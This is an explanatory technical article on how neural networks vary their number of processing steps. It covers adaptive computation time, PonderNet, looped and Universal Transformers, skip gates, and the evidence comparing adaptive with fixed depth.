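# Adaptive reasoning depth in neural networks: how a model decides how many steps to spend on an input

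## Depth, reasoning steps and why a network might vary them

Adaptive reasoning depth is the ability of a neural network to spend more processing steps on some inputs than on others. Most networks lack this ability. An image classifier with fifty layers runs all fifty whether the image shows a blank wall or a crowded street, and a standard language model uses about as much computation to produce the word "the" as the last digit of a long multiplication.

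Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave an early method by which a network learns when to stop. He wanted one because the length of a problem is a poor guide to the work it takes. Fermat, for example, stated his conjecture in a margin, but the proof took three and a half centuries. Varying depth can save computation on easy inputs and let a network solve problems it would fail if it stopped too soon.

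### Layers, hidden states and depth

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers using trained weights (the parameters), applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list passed between layers is called the hidden state, and its length is the network's width.

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each one. Every layer has an attention part, which brings information from other tokens' vectors into each token's vector, and a feedforward part, which processes each vector separately. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so a layer that outputs zero leaves the hidden state unchanged (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025, *A Little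 Depth Goes a Long Way*). After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and runs through the layers again.

Here, a step is one application of a layer, or of a block of layers treated as a unit, to the hidden state. Depth is the number of sequential steps before an output, and the hidden states along the way together are called a trajectory. Operations that run in parallel do not add depth. For example, mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks, which changes the parameters a step uses but not the number of steps.

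Counting layers is a rough measure of depth. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, ask whether a normalization operation should count as a layer, and whether attention is "deeper" than a plain linear layer. They instead count elementary operations along the longest path, which gives an upper bound of 11,662 for one token from Google's Gemma 3 27B. Layers or blocks are good enough for comparing one model with itself at different depths, which is most of what the field does.

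### Why extra width does not replace steps in sequence

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku to illustrate that two problems can require the same total work but differ in how much of it can be done in parallel. In an easy puzzle, many blanks can be filled independently, so adding helpers makes solving it faster. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, so extra helpers have to wait.

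Following a chain of facts takes more steps as the chain gets longer. Suppose a text lists who reports to whom, and the question asks for the person sixteen levels above Ann. Looking up one manager at a time takes sixteen steps. A faster method works on all the names at once. It finds each person's manager, then combines those links to find who is two levels above each person, then four, eight and sixteen. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, showed that for a task of this type with *k* hops, a depth proportional to log *k* is both sufficient and necessary for transformers of manageable size. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) states a stricter limit of one hop per layer, but the doubling method exceeds that limit when the network can read every link in advance. The required depth still grows with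 *k*, and avoiding that growth would take a much wider network.

Merrill and Sabharwal measured how well extra width substitutes for extra depth. They trained transformers to track the result of repeatedly shuffling five objects, and recorded the longest sequence on which each model stayed at least 95% accurate. Doubling that length took about 4.8 extra layers, whereas doubling the width of a six-layer model increased it by about seven tokens. By their fitted curves, a six-layer model of width 1,024 can track roughly 30 shuffles, and a 24-layer model of width 512 can track roughly 310.

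Nested arithmetic works similarly. In ((3 + 4) × (2 + 5)) − 6, the two additions can happen at once, but the multiplication has to come after them and the subtraction has to come last. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, trained small models on symbolic school-maths problems in which quantities depend on one another up to four levels deep. A one-layer model got 24.5% right, compared with about 14% for guessing. A model with eight distinct layers got 73.2%, as did a model that applied a single layer eight times. On adding 32 three-digit numbers, one layer applied once scored zero, while one layer applied twelve times scored 99.6%. Repeating a layer adds no parameters, so the improvement came from the extra steps.

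The theory concerns only the worst case, and Liu and colleagues grant that many particular instances have shortcuts or approximate answers that are good enough. Outside such sequential tasks, width can replace depth much more freely. In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) penalized width, layers and repeated passes in small image classifiers. Among models with at least 70% accuracy, the efficient ones ranged from 2 to 6 layers and from about 7 to 40 channels per layer (a measure of width). A shallow, wide network could therefore stand in for a narrow, deep one, though shallow networks tended to make different mistakes from deep ones.

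Extra steps do not guarantee a solution either. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026), ordinary transformers with repeated layers learned expressions nested one and two levels deep but failed to generalize exactly to deeper ones. The number of steps in a problem also need not equal the number a network takes. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) distinguishes the two counts because one pass updates every position in the text at once and may cover several steps of the problem or only part of one. The number of steps a query needs therefore depends on both the query and the network.

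### Three places to spend steps

**Distinct layers.** The model has a fixed stack of layers, each with its own parameters, and the number of layers sets its maximum depth. It can use less depth by skipping layers or by early exit, which means reading out the answer before the last layer. Even a limited stack can handle large problems. Merrill and Sabharwal give a construction that decides whether two points in a graph of *n* points are connected, using 18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ layers, so 32 layers suffice for 128 points and 80 layers for about two billion. However, the construction also pads the input with *n*³ blank tokens, which would be a bigger obstacle than depth at two billion points.

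**Repeated passes through the same layers.** A looped model applies one block again and again. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, write the update as

h₍ᵣ₊₁₎ = F(hᵣ), for r = 0, …, R − 1,

where h is the hidden state, F is the shared block and R is the number of passes. A block of L layers run R times has depth L × R with the parameters of only L layers. There is no built-in ceiling, though the returns are uneven: in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), more passes during training let models learn longer chains of facts, yet seven passes and eight passes both topped out at 16 hops.

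**Written reasoning.** A language model can generate text before its answer, and the tokens of that text are called thinking tokens. Within a transformer, information moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that it can return from a late layer to an early one only as a written token, which re-enters at the bottom. Writing therefore lets the model run all its layers again using what it has just worked out. Each token requires a full pass through the layers and carries very little information. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that on some problems the number of written tokens must grow faster than the logarithm of the input length, while logarithmic growth is enough for the number of loops. But the text can run as long as the budget allows, and people can read it. Many current models also have an effort setting, which controls how much of this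 text they produce.

A "step" can refer to different units. One step of written reasoning is a stretch of text that may take hundreds of passes through the stack of layers, so step counts based on different units can be compared only after converting them to a common measure of computation.

### Deciding before, during or after

A system can set the depth before the main computation starts. One version of the *Depth-Adaptive Transformer* (2019), a translation model, averages the encoded source sentence and feeds the result to a small classifier, which picks one number of blocks to use for the whole output. Alternatively, a small trained unit can use the hidden state after each step to decide whether to continue.

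Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, used the same looped model to test deciding the number of passes in advance and deciding during the work. In principle, deciding during the work is at least as good, because a unit with access to every intermediate state can ignore the later ones and copy the advance decision. The reverse is impossible unless the advance decider does the work itself. On their controlled tasks, deciding during the work took fewer passes for the same performance. The deciders took up about 8% of the parameters.

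Another arrangement is retrying, in which the model finishes an attempt, something checks the result, and failure triggers another round. *HALT* (2026) comes close to this with a search agent, a language model that looks up documents in rounds and stops once a check finds that the evidence supports its claims. On one set of multi-step questions, the check ended the search after 4.56 rounds on average, with 18.5% of answers exactly right. Cutting every search off at five rounds gave 18.7%, and letting the agent run its course gave 18.2% at 5.52 rounds. The check thus reduced the number of rounds modestly and left accuracy roughly unchanged. Unlike the other arrangements, a check can draw on a finished attempt, but only after the system has used the computation needed to produce it.

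### A worked example

Suppose 70% of queries need 2 steps and 30% need 8. A network that always takes 8 steps answers every query but wastes most of those steps. A network that took only the steps each query needs would average 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8 steps.

If the stopping rule mistakenly ends a tenth of the hard queries at step 2, the average falls to 3.62 steps, and the model answers up to 3% of all queries wrongly as a result. The loss may be smaller because some early answers may be right by luck. The table adds a few other policies, on the assumptions that every query stopped too early gets a wrong answer and that extra steps do no harm.

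| Policy | Average steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps for every query | 2.00 | 70% |
| 4 steps for every query | 4.00 | 70% |
| 8 steps for a random 30%, 2 for the rest | 3.80 | 79% |
| A tenth of hard queries stopped at 2 | 3.62 | 97% |
| Perfect allocation | 3.80 | 100% |
| A tenth of easy queries run to 8 | 4.22 | 100% |
| 2 steps, a perfect check, failures restarted for 8 | 4.40 | 100% |
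| 8 steps for every query | 8.00 | 100% |

Average depth alone is a misleading measure because stopping too soon on hard queries lowers it, while running too long on easy ones raises it even though that error is harmless. The random policy has the same average depth as perfect allocation but scores 21 points lower, and that gap shows the benefit of knowing the right depth for each query.

### How researchers judge these methods

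Researchers usually plot accuracy against average computation. The upper edge of the plot is the accuracy–compute frontier, the best accuracy reachable at each level of average computation. A method is on the frontier if no alternative is at least as accurate with less computation, or more accurate with the same amount. Claiming that a method is on the frontier requires evidence of both accuracy and computation, and *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference* (2026) calls for executed depth, operation counts or measured speed alongside accuracy.

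The natural baseline for adaptive depth is a fixed depth with the same average compute, and the choice of baseline greatly affects the apparent gain. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (Mishra, Padres and colleagues, 2026) tested Ouro-1.4B, an open looped language model that makes up to four passes. Averaged across four benchmarks of generated answers, the model solved 35.8% of problems with two fixed passes, 60.5% with three and 64.2% with four. With adaptive exits, it averaged 2.63 passes and solved 58.0%. That is 22 points more than with two fixed passes, but much of the gain comes from the extra 0.63 of a pass. Assigning two or three passes at random would solve roughly 51.4% at the same average, based on linear interpolation between the fixed results. The exit rule therefore adds between six and seven points. At an average of 3.21 passes, it adds about one point by the same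 calculation.

A fixed baseline can also be unfairly weak. When Mishra and colleagues forced another looped model, built for two passes, to answer after one, its performance fell to zero. Any adaptive method would look good compared with that baseline. *Learning When to Think* (2026) guards against this problem by training separate fixed-depth versions from the same components and tuning them at each budget. At equal average depth, adaptive methods often perform better than fixed ones. Butkus and colleagues found this for images, and *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) found it for two looped language models on school-maths problems.

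The remaining comparison is with an oracle, which uses the correct answers to choose the best depth for each input and so can't be deployed. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) scores each input at the number of passes that gave the best result, and reports the gap between that score and the actual stopping rule's score. Le and colleagues explain that this is useful for diagnosis. A large gap means that a better choice of depth could help, whereas a low oracle score means that the right answer seldom appears at any depth.

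Oracles can also show that there is little to gain from exiting early. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) gave an exit rule advance knowledge of how closely each layer's output matched the final layer's. With a loss of up to five points of accuracy allowed, the rule could skip between 0% and about 7% of the layers in six language models. This kind of oracle is built on the assumption that full depth is ideal, but an earlier layer sometimes gives better results. In *When Less Compute Is More* (2026), which studied models that detect outliers in data, exiting at the best layer for each dataset beat the final layer by 4.7% to 7.3% on average.

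Part of any such gain may be luck. On four-option questions, a model that chose answers at random, independently at each of four depths, would score 68% under an oracle that picks the best depth for each question. Successive hidden states are far from independent, so the real inflation should be smaller, but an oracle with more depths to choose from has more chances to find one where a guess happens to be correct.

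## Learned halting: adaptive computation time and PonderNet

A deployed model can choose its depth without an oracle by using a halting unit, a small trained output that gives a number after every step indicating how strongly to stop. Graves's adaptive computation time (ACT) trains this unit together with the rest of the network. *PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) keeps the unit but changes what its output means and how training scores it.

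Both papers used networks that are tiny by current standards. Graves's networks had a single recurrent layer of 128 to 1,500 units, and most of the test problems were artificial. The results are therefore mainly of historical interest, but the mechanisms are still used.

### How adaptive computation time works

Graves designed ACT for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state from each item to the next. An ordinary recurrent network updates its state once per item, but a network with ACT can update it several times before moving on, using the same weights each time. An extra input flag marks whether an update is the first for the current item.

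After step *n* on an item, the halting unit computes

hₙ = σ(W·sₙ + b),

where sₙ is the hidden state, W and b are trained parameters, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The network adds up these outputs as it goes and stops at step N, the first step at which the total reaches 1 − ε:

N = the smallest n for which h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ ≥ 1 − ε.

Graves set ε to 0.01. Without this small allowance the network could never stop after a single step, because σ never quite reaches 1.

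Next, the algorithm assigns a weight to each step. Every step before the last gets its own halting output as its weight. The last step gets the remainder,

R = 1 − (h₁ + … + hₙ₋₁), taken at n = N,

so that the weights add up to exactly 1. The network then passes on the weighted average of all its hidden states, rather than the final one, and averages its outputs in the same way.

Averaging makes training easier because a slightly different halting output gives a slightly different average, so ordinary gradient descent can train the halting output. Graves considered drawing the stopping step at random instead, but expected the noise to build up over a long sequence, since each halting decision affects the later ones. Averaging assumes that a blend of two hidden states is itself a meaningful hidden state. Graves thought this reasonable, partly because training tends to concentrate the weight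 on a single step, leaving nothing to blend.

If the halting outputs on some item are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the running total goes 0.1, 0.4, 1.1, so the network stops at N = 3. The remainder is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the three steps get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The third output, 0.7, only brings the total past the halting threshold and isn't used as a weight.

Nothing so far discourages the network from taking as many steps as it can. Graves therefore added a ponder cost of N + R for each item, which is 3.6 in the example:

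total loss = prediction loss + τ × (sum of N + R over all items).

The time penalty τ sets how much an extra step must reduce prediction error to be worth taking. Graves found no obvious way to choose τ and listed the method's sensitivity to it as a weakness. To keep early training under control, he capped N, usually at 100, and initialized b to 1, which makes an untrained halting unit output about 0.73, so the network stops after about two steps.

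### Why the cost jumps

N is a whole number, so the ponder cost cannot change smoothly everywhere. In the earlier example, the cost stays at 3.6 as the third halting output falls from 0.7 to 0.59. Just below 0.59, the running total no longer reaches 0.99, and the network has to take a fourth step. If that step is enough, the remainder is about 0.01 and the cost jumps to about 4.01.

Gradient descent relies on the local slope of the cost, which gives no information about upcoming jumps. Graves therefore treated N as a constant and let training reduce only R. Lowering R eventually removes steps. In the example, raising the second halting output from 0.3 lowers the cost steadily from 3.6 towards 3.01. At 0.89, the network stops after two steps and the cost drops to 2.9. An earlier version of Graves's paper described the cost as smooth, before several colleagues pointed out the jumps.

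For any step before the last, the resulting gradient is

∂(total loss)/∂hₙ = (∂L/∂y)·(yₙ − y_N) + (∂L/∂s)·(sₙ − s_N) − τ,

where L is the prediction loss and y and s are the averaged output and state. Raising hₙ moves weight from the last step to step *n*. The first two terms measure whether this would make the prediction worse or better, and −τ is a constant push towards stopping sooner. For the last step the gradient is zero. The network therefore gets no direct evidence about whether a further step would have helped, because it never computes that step. It can lengthen its computation only indirectly, when training lowers the earlier halting outputs far enough that the total falls short.

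Charging for N + R may look roundabout, given that there is a smooth formula for the expected number of steps. Graves tried that formula as well. In this version, hₙ is the probability of stopping at step *n* if the network has not stopped already, so the probability of stopping exactly at step *n* is

pₙ = hₙ × (1 − h₁) × … × (1 − hₙ₋₁),

and training penalizes the sum of n × pₙ. Networks learned to "cheat", as Graves put it. They set the first halting output just below the threshold, kept the following ones at zero for as long as they wanted to go on computing, and then raised the output to stop.

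Suppose the first output is 0.98, the next eight are 0 and the tenth is 1. Step 1 then has a probability of 0.98 and step 10 a probability of 0.02, so the expected number of steps is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18, even though the network runs ten. The tenth state has a weight of only 0.02 in the average, but the network can offset this by making the vectors at that step very large. If they are 500 times the size of those at the first step, they contribute 10 to the average, compared with 0.98 from the first step, and the ten-step result dominates. The penalty N + R closes this loophole by counting every step the network runs.

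### PonderNet reads the same numbers as probabilities

PonderNet goes back to treating each halting output as the probability of stopping now, given that the network has not stopped yet. The table applies both methods to the same three outputs.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Left for later steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting output | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | |
| Running total in ACT | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 | |
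| Weight in ACT | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Stopping probability in PonderNet | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.441 | 0.189 |

PonderNet's probability of halting at step 2 is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, because the network continues past step 1 with probability 0.9. Its probability of halting at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.441, where the first 0.7 is the probability of continuing past step 2 and the second is the probability of then halting at step 3. That leaves 0.189 for later steps, whereas ACT assigns all its weight by step 3.

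The network cannot run for an unlimited number of steps during training, so Banino and colleagues stop it at the first step where the cumulative halting probability exceeds 0.95. In this example, the total is 0.811 after three steps, so the network would continue to a fourth. If the halting output at the fourth step were 0.8, the total would reach 0.962 and the network would stop. The remaining probability is either added to the last step or eliminated by scaling up all the probabilities to sum to 1.

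The loss is

loss = Σ pₙ × L(y, ŷₙ) + β × KL(p ‖ p_G),

where y is the correct answer, ŷₙ is the prediction at step *n*, and L scores a single prediction. The first part is the expected loss, that is, each step's loss weighted by the probability of stopping there. ACT averages the outputs and then scores the average. PonderNet scores each output and then averages the scores.

Suppose the correct answer is 5 and the three steps predict 2, 4 and 6. With ACT's weights, the average is 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.6 × 6 = 5, so the prediction loss is zero even though no step produced the right answer. If PonderNet has a limit of three steps and assigns the leftover probability to the third, its probabilities are 0.1, 0.27 and 0.63. The squared errors are 9, 1 and 1, so the expected loss is 1.8. PonderNet's training thus pushes a step to produce a usable answer if it has a real chance of being the last.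 It also removes the benefit of the cheating that Graves saw, because a huge vector at an unlikely step does not affect the loss at a likely one.

The second part of the loss replaces the ponder cost. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. It compares the network's stopping probabilities with a prior, p_G, which is the geometric distribution that results from stopping with the same probability λ at every step. The prior's average is 1/λ steps, so a λ of 0.2 pulls the network towards about five. Banino and colleagues argue that matching a prior is better than minimizing steps, because the prior gives every number of steps some probability and so encourages the network to try them all. λ is also easier to set than τ, because people can estimate how many steps a task should take.

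The pull toward the prior can be very weak. With λ at 0.5 and a limit of three steps, the prior is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The example's halting probabilities of 0.1, 0.27 and 0.63 have a divergence of about 0.44 from this prior. Banino and colleagues set β to 0.01, so the penalty is about 0.0044.

The PonderNet paper also claims that the method's gradients are unbiased, unlike ACT's, and have low variance, unlike those of REINFORCE, which tries out random choices and makes the successful ones more likely. The argument is that PonderNet runs all the steps during training and computes the expected loss exactly, so it doesn't have to ignore jumps or rely on random draws. This is right for a fixed maximum number of steps. With the cut-off at 0.95, though, the maximum depends on the halting outputs, so small jumps remain whenever it changes. They affect only about 5% of the probability, whereas ACT's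 jumps can change the cost by a large part of a step.

Because the calculation is exact, training saves no computation by stopping early on an input. Chaining several PonderNet modules also quickly becomes impractical, since the loss has to cover every combination of stopping steps. Three modules with ten possible steps each give 1,000 combinations, where ACT would need at most 30 steps. Banino and colleagues suggest making one stopping decision for a whole input instead of a separate one for each item.

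### Choosing the step at test time

At each step, a trained PonderNet stops at random with a probability equal to its halting output, and it returns the prediction from the step where it stops. If the halting output at step 1 is 0.1, the network stops there one time in ten, even if its first prediction is poor. The same input can therefore get different answers on different runs.

In *PALBERT*, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022) measured how much this randomness hurts performance. They added PonderNet to ALBERT, a pretrained language model that applies the same layer twelve times, and tested it on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Plain ALBERT averaged 84.0 on the development sets, and the PonderNet version averaged 81.2. The drop seems to come largely from the sampling. On the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, sampling scored 73.5, while averaging the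 predictions of all the steps scored 76.8, though averaging saves no computation. A fixed rule of stopping once the cumulative stopping probability passes one half did as well, at 77.3. With this rule and a larger halting unit that reads two successive hidden states, the GLUE average rose to 84.2, slightly above both plain ALBERT and ALBERT with a fixed nine layers, which averaged 83.4.

In *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time*, a forerunner of PonderNet, Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov (2017) also treated the number of steps as a random variable with a geometric prior. They regarded ACT as an ad hoc approximation to such a model. To get usable gradients, they replaced each yes-or-no draw in training with a random number that usually falls close to 0 or 1. At test time, the network follows a fixed rule and stops at the first halting output above 0.5.

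They tested this on image classifiers that make 1,344 halting decisions, one for each patch of the image. The method matched ACT's trade-off between speed and accuracy. With this many decisions, training with REINFORCE gave gradients with about a hundred times the variance, and accuracy suffered, though REINFORCE was competitive with 21 or 84 decisions. When Figurnov and colleagues applied the 0.5 rule to networks trained with ACT, accuracy fell by at least 5%. These networks evidently still depended on the blend, contrary to Graves's expectation that training would concentrate the weight on one step.

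The rule that turns halting outputs into a decision to stop can matter as much as the outputs themselves. Suppose a network's halting output is 0.3 at every step. ACT's running total crosses 0.99 at step 4, while sampling stops after 3.3 steps on average. Stopping when the cumulative halting probability reaches one half takes 2 steps, and raising that threshold to nine tenths takes 7. A rule that requires a single output above 0.5 runs to the step cap and saves no computation.

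Eyzaguirre and Soto (2020), in *Differentiable Adaptive Computation Time for Visual Reasoning*, kept a blended answer but found a way to know when it is safe to stop. Their network blends predictions instead of hidden states, so it does not need Graves's assumption about the states. After each step it outputs a number between 0 and 1 for its uncertainty. The product of these numbers so far, u, limits how much the later steps can change the blended answer:

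new answer = u × latest prediction + (1 − u) × old answer,

where u is the value from before the latest step. Training runs every step, with a penalty on the sum of the u values. At test time the network stops once the second-best answer could not overtake the best one even if every remaining step went entirely its way. If the best answer has a probability of 0.8, the second-best 0.15, u is 0.01 and five steps remain, the best can fall only to about 0.76 and the second-best can rise only to 0.20, so stopping is safe. Eyzaguirre and Soto reported that this worked on questions about images, whereas ACT on the same network neither improved the results nor meaningfully varied the number of steps.

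### What ACT did in 2016

Graves tested ACT on four artificial problems and one body of real text. For each value of τ, he trained 20 networks from different random starting points. On the artificial problems, he counted an answer as wrong if any part of it was wrong.

**Parity.** The input was a list of 64 numbers, some of them 1 or −1 and the rest 0, and the network had to determine whether the number of non-zero entries was odd. It received the whole list at once, so without ACT it had only one step, and it got almost 40% wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and a τ of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%. In the more successful networks, the number of steps rose roughly in line with the number of non-zero entries. But with some of the smallest values of τ, it rose sharply once there were more than about 32 non-zero entries, which Graves took as a sign of an inefficient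 method.

**Logic.** Each input held two true-or-false values and a list of up to ten logical operations to apply one after another, and the network had to carry the result over to the next input. The error was about 20% without ACT and practically zero for every τ of 0.01 or less. The number of steps rose gradually as the list grew from five operations to ten, but some networks took more than ten steps to evaluate a single operation. Graves suggested that the networks had learned one method for short lists and another for long ones.

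**Addition.** The network read up to five numbers of up to five digits each and kept a running sum. Networks with ACT solved the task at every τ that Graves tried. The number of steps grew about linearly with the number of digits, by close to one step per digit in the most efficient networks, much as in addition by hand.

In the sorting task, the network read between 2 and 15 numbers one by one and then output their order. ACT reduced the error from about 12% to about 6%, but the best networks with ACT used roughly nine times as much computation as networks without ACT. They did most of the extra computation near the end of the list, when they had read most of the numbers and could compare them.

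When the network predicted the next character in raw Wikipedia pages, ACT made little difference to the error. The network took extra steps at the spaces between words, and still more at commas and full stops, perhaps in preparation for predicting the next stretch of text. It took no extra steps on random ID numbers, which are hard to predict however much computation is used. The number of steps therefore tracked something other than the difficulty of the next prediction, and Graves hoped that it could help to separate structure from noise.

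These experiments compare networks that could take extra steps with networks that had only one step per item, so they do not show that varying the number of steps, rather than just allowing more of them, helped. Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018), in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated the parity and addition tasks with networks that take the same number of steps on every item. They counted a task as solved at 98% accuracy.

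| Task | Method | Average steps per item | Training updates until solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | ACT, best τ | 1.81 | 53,000 |
| Parity | Two steps for every item | 2 | 22,000 |
| Addition | ACT, best τ | 5.08 | 899,000 |
| Addition | Three steps for every item | 3 | 997,000 |
| Addition | Five steps for every item | 5 | 514,000 |

On parity, the best ACT network took slightly fewer steps than the fixed-step network but needed more than twice as much training. On addition, three fixed steps were enough, and a network with five fixed steps learned the task much faster than an ACT network that averaged nearly the same number. ACT also failed on addition at two of the four values of τ, a worse result than Graves's, though Fojo and colleagues used a higher learning rate and a different training arrangement. Fixed networks still require choosing the number of steps, since two steps solve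 parity but not addition. Even so, on these two tasks most of the benefit that Graves observed seems to come simply from having extra steps.

Early evidence from other tasks was also mixed. In *Learning to Reason with Adaptive Computation*, Neumann, Stenetorp and Riedel (2016) used ACT to decide how many times a network should look back and forth between two sentences before judging whether one follows from the other. The adaptive network took five steps on average and got 82.7% right, compared with 76.2% for a fixed two steps, 81.7% for four and 81.0% for eight. This is a fairer comparison than Graves's and it favours ACT, though by only one point over the best fixed setting. Their own version of a simpler model with no repeated steps got 83.8% with fewer than half as many parameters. *Layer Flexible Adaptive Computational Time* (2018) also reported only marginal benefits from ACT over ordinary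 recurrent networks.

### Halting word by word in the Universal Transformer

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) applied ACT to the transformer. A Universal Transformer is an early looped model in which each position in the text has its own halting output and running total. When a position's total crosses the threshold, the model copies that position's state forward unchanged. Other positions can still read it through attention while they continue. The process ends when every position has halted or the model reaches a maximum number of steps. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) used a version of this scheme with conditional probabilities, as in PonderNet.

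The main test was bAbI, a set of 20 types of question about very short stories. In one story, Mary goes to the bathroom, picks up an apple and drops it, and the question is where the apple is. Some types of question need one sentence from the story, called a supporting fact, and others need two or three. The model took an average of 2.3 steps per position on questions that need one supporting fact, 3.1 on those that need two and 3.8 on those that need three. In the three-fact stories, which are much longer and contain more irrelevant sentences, many positions halted after one or two steps and only a few continued beyond that.

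The effect on accuracy is less clear. When one model learned all 20 types from the larger training set, the error was 0.29% with halting and 0.47% without. Each figure comes from the best of ten training runs, chosen by validation score. The average over the ten runs was 1.12%, with a reported variation of 1.62, so the difference between the two best runs may well be luck.

LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, gives stronger evidence. Its makers selected passages where people need the earlier sentences to guess the word. Dehghani and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns more probability to the correct word. They suggested that halting improves learning by encouraging the model to take fewer steps on some words. The model with halting took 8.2 steps on average and had a perplexity of 142. Fixed models scored 319 with six steps, 202 with eight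 and 239 with nine, so the advantage did not come simply from taking more steps. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 17–18% to 19%. Halting made practically no difference on passages that had not been filtered for difficulty, and it slightly worsened machine translation.

### What PonderNet improved

Banino and colleagues tested PonderNet on parity, the task on which ACT had shown the greatest benefit, using the same small network of 128 units. PonderNet was more accurate than ACT and used less computation during training. PonderNet took about three steps on inputs like those in training.

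A harder version of the test used lists of 96 numbers. The networks trained on lists with 1 to 48 non-zero entries and were tested on lists with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate and increased its average to about five steps, while ACT did no better than guessing. The difference is large for such a small change to the method, but this is a single artificial task, and extrapolation of this kind is fragile. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* found that looped models with similar training accuracy could behave completely differently on binary addition with longer numbers than in training.

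PonderNet was also much less sensitive to its settings than ACT. Banino and colleagues trained ten networks for each of several priors, and PonderNet failed at parity only with a λ of 0.9, which gives a prior mean of 1.1 steps. With a λ of 0.1, the prior mean is ten steps, but the networks learned to use about three. ACT solved the task for only a few values of τ, and even with those values its results varied greatly between runs.

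These tests, however, varied the prior and kept its weight β at 0.01. A network can easily depart from a prior with so little weight, which would account for much of the robustness. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) trained language models with PonderNet's loss and found that the models used most of the available steps with β at 0.01 but stopped early with β at 0.1.

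On bAbI, Banino and colleagues put PonderNet into the same architecture as the Universal Transformer, so the halting method was the main difference. Both versions solved all 20 types of question. PonderNet's average error was 0.15% and the Universal Transformer's was 0.29%, but the reported variation, 0.9 and 1.4 points respectively, was far larger than the gap. PonderNet used 1,658 steps, about a sixth of the 10,161 used by the Universal Transformer with ACT. Banino and colleagues do not explain exactly what they counted, so the ratio is better evidence of a large saving than of its precise size.

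Their last test required a model to combine facts. The model stored pairs of images, such as A with B and B with C, and then had to infer that A and C belong together. PonderNet got 97.9% of these inferences right and the Universal Transformer got 85.6%. Both scored between 97% and 99% on pairs they had stored directly, so the gap appeared only when an answer required a further step. MEMO, a network designed for this task, scored 98.3%.

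Looped language models later adopted both designs, and *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) places Ouro's exit gate in the same family. However, training a gate jointly with a language model can fail. In *AdaPonderLM* (2026), a model with a single small gate often ended up stopping almost no tokens early or stopping all of them at the first step.

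## Gates that skip a step

A gate controls whether the network applies a single step, skips it, or blends its result with the previous state. The gate is either a trained number between 0 and 1 or a trained yes-or-no choice. A network with gates can skip its third step and still run its fourth, whereas a halting unit ends the whole computation at some step.

### A soft gate for visual questions

Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, built MAC, a network that answers questions about computer-drawn scenes of blocks, balls and cylinders. A typical question asks whether the block in front of one object has the same colour as the thing to the right of another. MAC applies the same unit 12 times. At each step, the unit picks out the words of the question that matter next, which gives a vector c for the current reasoning operation. It uses c and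 its memory m to pick out part of the image, then combines what it finds with the old memory into a candidate memory m′. An optional gate blends the two:

mᵢ = gᵢ × mᵢ₋₁ + (1 − gᵢ) × m′ᵢ, where gᵢ = σ(W·cᵢ + b).

Here σ, W and b have the same roles as in ACT's halting unit. Suppose one entry of the memory is 4 and the candidate's entry is 10. If W·c + b is 2.2, then g is 0.9 and the new entry is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6, so the step changes little. If W·c + b is −2.2, then g is 0.1 and the new entry is 9.4.

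The gate's input, the operation c, depends only on the question and the earlier operations, so the gate gets no information about the image or how far the work has progressed. It can shorten the reasoning for a simple question but not for a simple image. It also loses some of the memory at each step it mostly skips. After five steps with g at 0.9, only 59% of the original memory is left.

Adding the gate raised accuracy on held-out questions from 98.9% to 99.4%, which removes about 40% of the errors. With a tenth of the training data, the gate lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 83.1%. In that setting, the gate's starting value mattered more than its presence. A gate that, by Hudson and Manning's description, initially favoured new results scored 68.5%, while one with a neutral start scored 84.9%. The network probably had more steps than it needed for this task, since *Learning the meanings of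 function words from grounded language* (2023), which reuses MAC, reports 97.9% accuracy with only four steps. The ablation measures only accuracy, so it does not show whether the gate closed more often on easy questions.

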